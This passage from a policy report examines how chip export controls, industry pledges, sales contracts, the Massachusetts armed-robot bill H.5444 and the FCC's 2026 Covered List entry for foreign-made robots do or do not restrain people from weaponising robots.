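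The November rule could slow the largest Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to advanced chips. Slower releases might delay better planners for robots.

Models that move a robot's limbs need much less computing. A data centre could give Chinese customers access to 700 H100s and stay below the threshold. With those chips, the 50,000 GPU-hours of training for the first GR00T model would take about three days. A newer model that needed 20 times as much computing would take two months. Adapting an existing model takes even fewer chips. NVIDIA's example run for GR00T N1.7 used at most eight processors, about 1% of the threshold if they were H100s.

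The rule can do almost nothing about robot models that are already trained. It requires licences for chips, not for model weights, and it can't remove a file from a robot. It also deletes the export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Keeping that category would hardly have helped, because it covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. NVIDIA published the weights of the first GR00T model, and its 50,000 H100 hours of training come to less than 2 × 10²³ operations, even at the chips' full 16-bit speed.

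The rule also doesn't cover the computer inside the robot. A Jetson T5000 isn't a controlled chip under the performance test, and a robot that runs its own model doesn't need rented computing in a data centre. BIS could require a licence before a Chinese company trains its next large planner abroad, but that wouldn't affect a robot running last year's model on a second-hand module.

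## Selling and importing whole robots

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, or the software behind them, and not to help anyone else do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible. Their open letter, reprinted in I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), describes the new robots as cheaper, easier to operate and able to reach places that earlier machines couldn't. Fortune (2022) quotes its warning that arming such robots "raises new risks of harm and serious ethical issues". The companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

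The pledge sets no penalty and names nobody to judge a breach. It also covers only what the signatories do themselves. If the armed robots in Haiti were Unitree Go2s, Unitree may still have kept its promise, since a dealer could have sold the robots and someone else could have added the guns. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, seemed to accept that a pledge wasn't enough. The Robot Report quotes him as saying that "we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" the technology.

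Buyers could also go to other companies. Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells four-legged robots to armed forces, did not sign, and a gun maker had shown a rifle on a Ghost Robotics robot a year earlier. An update to Michigan Tech (2022) describes a video from a Chinese company in which a drone drops off a robot dog with a machine gun on its back.

### What a seller can put in the contract

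In February 2021, the Brooklyn art group MSCHF tested Boston Dynamics' terms of sale by mounting a paintball gun on a Spot robot and letting people on the internet take turns driving it around a gallery. Boston Dynamics condemned the plan before the event and pointed out that its terms forbade customers to use its products to harm or intimidate people or animals. A breach would void the warranty and end updates, service, repairs and replacement, but the company's statement did not threaten to switch the robot off.

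MSCHF went ahead. It claimed that Boston Dynamics had offered it two more Spots, worth about $149,000 at the list price of $74,500 each, if it removed the gun. If that is true, the company expected a gift to work better than enforcing its contract.

The stated penalties matter to a customer who wants the robot to last. A factory that uses ten Spots for inspections would lose a lot without repairs and updates, but a gallery show needs the robot for only a few hours. MSCHF also announced its plans, so its case, like that of the voice-controlled rifle, is a poor guide to customers who don't disclose theirs.

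Unitree has taken a milder approach. Its product page for the G1 humanoid calls it a civilian robot and asks users not to make dangerous modifications or use it in hazardous ways, but states no penalty for doing so. A request may be all that Unitree can realistically manage for a cheap robot that many customers buy through dealers, whereas Boston Dynamics sells fewer, more expensive machines and can get to know its customers.

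A stronger contract would give the maker the right to disable a robot after a breach. The maker would also need a way to disable it, such as a permission that the robot has to renew online. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who buys a used Spot from a bankrupt warehouse hasn't promised Boston Dynamics anything, unless the robot's software requires each new owner to accept the terms.

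### State bills against armed robots

A criminal law would bind the second owner too. Massachusetts legislators have been working on a bill to create one since 2023. Boston Dynamics supports the bill, arguing that it would protect the public and stabilize a new market. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and two industry groups also back it.

The current version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, makes it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot, including a drone, with a weapon mounted on it. A first offence carries at least 18 months in custody and up to five years in state prison, and a fourth carries 10 to 15 years. The bill also forbids using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or to criminally harass or physically restrain someone. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or ask a court to stop it.

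The bill defines a weapon by its purpose, as a device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or injury. That avoids listing every gun part, but it leaves some doubt about whether a paintball gun, which its maker designed for sport, counts as a weapon. MSCHF's safest course under such a law would be to ask the state attorney general for a waiver, which the bill allows for educational or entertainment purposes.

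Police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger. They would need a warrant to use the robot wherever an officer acting in person would need one, and would have to report all uses quarterly. The US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard, and defence contractors working within their contracts would be exempt.

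The bill doesn't require makers to build anything into their robots. A company that sells an unarmed robot commits no offence if the buyer later adds a gun. The law therefore costs makers little, which may help explain their support, but the police have to find the offender.

The state House of Representatives passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). The Senate referred it to its Ways and Means Committee the next day, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* showed no further action at the end of August. Formal sessions had been due to end on 31 July. Healy's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026) explains that new rules let legislators hold later sessions for bills in conference committees, where six members settle differences between the two chambers. At the end of August, the bill was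 still in Ways and Means and hadn't reached that stage. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) had suggested another route, adding the measure to a larger economic development bill.

Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, a bill on armed robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because it would have limited police use too much. New York legislators have proposed similar measures. Meanwhile, Mintz notes, people in the United States are selling robots with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs.

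### How the United States barred new foreign robots

Federal agencies have intervened much more forcefully at the border, though for a different reason, national security. Most electronic devices need equipment authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before anyone can import, market or sell them. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and nothing on the list can receive a new authorisation.

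On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding on foreign-made robots. The next day, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the agency's Covered List. The law requires the FCC to list whatever the agencies identify. A company applying to sell a new robot must now certify that the listing doesn't cover the robot.

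The agencies gave three main reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy if supplies stopped, robots' cameras and other sensors could help foreign intelligence services watch Americans, and attackers could "remotely commandeer the robots". Their evidence included a 2026 security flaw that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). All three reasons concern what a maker, a hostile government or a hacker might do, not what an owner might do.

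The broad definition of a robot covers a machine that moves on the ground at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. It must also have a sensor, a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls it. The software expressly includes "AI or machine-learning model weights", according to Tom's Hardware. Humanoids, four-legged robots, warehouse vehicles, delivery robots and many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers qualify. The definition excludes road and rail vehicles, drones, underwater craft, medical devices and fixed factory arms. It also seems to exclude robots with no data connection, even though online services can do least to restrain them.

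### Which robots count as foreign

The listing uses a cost test from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing. A robot counts as domestic only if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

Suppose an American company assembles a robot in Ohio from $10,000 worth of components, including $4,000 worth of Chinese joints. American parts can then make up at most 60% of the cost, so the robot counts as foreign. Buying the same joints from Japan wouldn't help, because parts from allies also count as foreign. If the company cut its foreign parts to $3,000, the robot would qualify in 2028 but not in 2029.

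A cost test addresses the supply-chain risk fairly directly, but it's a poor test for remote takeover. That risk depends on the robot's software, its update keys and the servers it connects to, none of which the test measures. Sidley notes that foreign design doesn't disqualify a robot, so one with American motors could pass despite having foreign-written firmware. A robot with carefully audited American software could also fail because its motors are German. Domestic production does put the factory within reach of American courts, which gives the government some power over the maker if it finds a flaw.

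The test also applies regardless of the maker's nationality, so a Swiss or South Korean robot faces the same bar as a Chinese one, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes recent listings as widely understood to target China. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's rule on connected cars applies only to products linked to China or Russia, and gives carmakers several years to adapt.

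A foreign-made robot can still reach the market if the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) grants it a "Conditional Approval". The applicant must disclose its ownership, suppliers, and where its design and software come from. It must also say how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest in the United States. K&L Gates (2026) sees this process as built around commitments to move manufacturing rather than as a purely technical security check. Companies must apply by 1 January 2028 and then report progress every quarter. If a company breaks its commitments, the department can end the approval and permanently bar the company from reapplying.

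### Lessons from the drone listing

The robot listing came after one for drones, which the agencies wrote differently. On 22 December 2025, the FCC listed all foreign-made drones and their critical components, and it has since revised the exceptions several times. For example, toy drones are now exempt, and models on a Pentagon-approved list are exempt until 2028.

| | Drones | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
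| Parts sold separately | Critical components listed | Not listed |
| Products that pass the Buy American test | Exempt until 1 January 2028 | Not covered, with no end date |
| Who can approve an exception | Department of War or Department of Homeland Security | Department of War only |
| Permission to update existing models | About a month after the listing | Same day |

The delay over updates mattered because a rule that took effect in December 2025 stopped makers from changing equipment on the Covered List, even equipment the FCC had authorised years earlier. Applied strictly, the rule would have prevented makers from fixing security flaws in robots that the agencies had just called a security risk.

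The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) immediately waived that rule for robots. Until at least 1 January 2029, makers can send software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers," including security patches and updates that keep a robot working with new operating systems. An update that stopped a robot from operating with a weapon might count as mitigating harm, but the notice doesn't mention one. If the waiver lapses in 2029, makers could find it harder to add new safeguards to foreign robots that Americans already own.

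### What the listing leaves alone

According to FCC (2026), the listing still lets people use robots they own, shops import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised, and federal agencies buy whatever they like. It also doesn't restrict what owners do with their robots. Subject to any applicable weapons laws, someone who buys an authorised Unitree robot or an American one can put a gun on it as easily as before.

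The protection for existing models may not last. The FCC has created a procedure for limiting old authorisations so that a company can no longer import or market the product (FCC, 2025). According to Pillsbury, the FCC has already proposed to stop imports of some previously approved foreign drones that it considers "military-grade".

Existing models will also age. The waiver for updates doesn't cover hardware, so a maker whose camera supplier goes out of business can't simply fit a different camera. In October 2026, the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that the permission went to Intel, for foreign-made factory robots. Wiley sees the decision as a sign that the FCC will consider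 more such requests while it writes permanent rules. There seems to be no public record of a Conditional Approval for a new ground robot.

### How makers and critics responded

Unitree was about to sell shares in Shanghai when the FCC acted. Three days later, Unitree warned investors in an updated prospectus that its future models might be barred from the US market, but stressed that its main existing products were still authorised. Companies have a legal reason to disclose such risks, so the warning doesn't show how much business Unitree expects to lose. In *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports*, Chen (2026) found that other Chinese companies were still working out how their products would be affected. Makers of household robots seemed surprised, and TechRadar's *First drones, now robot vacuums* quotes one response: "We are seeking further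 clarity".

*China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts argue the restrictions will slow American robotics research. It appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but the argument is plausible. A laboratory can more easily afford to break a Go2, which sells for a few thousand dollars, than a Spot. Laboratories can still buy models the FCC has authorised, so any damage should appear gradually, as newer foreign robots improve and Americans can't get them. The extent of the damage will depend largely on whether American makers produce a cheap alternative in the meantime.

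### Could radio approval carry a rule about use?

A major advantage of enforcing restrictions through equipment authorisation is that almost every robot needs it, including American robots, which also contain radios. A misuse restriction attached to the approval could therefore cover all makers, including those that never signed a pledge. Four things would have to change before this could work.

The FCC would need the legal authority. It can't add anything to the Covered List on its own, and the agencies' finding on robots concerns where the robots are made. The law lets agencies consider the "safety of United States persons", so they could perhaps make a finding about robots that lack some safeguard. A new act of Congress would be much less open to challenge in court than such a finding.

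The rule would also have to set requirements that a laboratory can test on a sample robot before sale, so it couldn't depend on what a future owner will do. A laboratory could check that a robot accepts only signed firmware or broadcasts an identity, as drones must. It could also give the robot a standard set of tasks involving weapons and count how many it refuses, though someone would first have to set an acceptable error rate.

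Approval would also have to cover later updates. If the FCC had approved DJI's drones on the condition that they keep their geofencing, DJI would have needed permission to remove it in 2025. The FCC's existing rules on changes to authorised equipment are a starting point, but they cover issues such as radio performance and security rather than misuse.

Finally, the FCC would have to check products after approval and act when a safeguard failed. It has shown some willingness to do this for hardware. In October it barred two products from sale because they contained parts from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. It could also bar a robot from sale if its weapons safeguard failed, but that would not affect the robots already in people's homes.

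The Department of War could try a smaller version sooner. It already attaches conditions to its approvals and demands quarterly reports, so it could ask foreign makers to screen customers and report any robots that have been armed. The disclosures Sidley describes cover ownership, supply chains and investment, but not what customers do with the robots. Even with such conditions, the department would be supervising makers of unarmed robots. If an owner attached a gun a year later, the police would have to handle it, under a law like the one Massachusetts has not yet passed.
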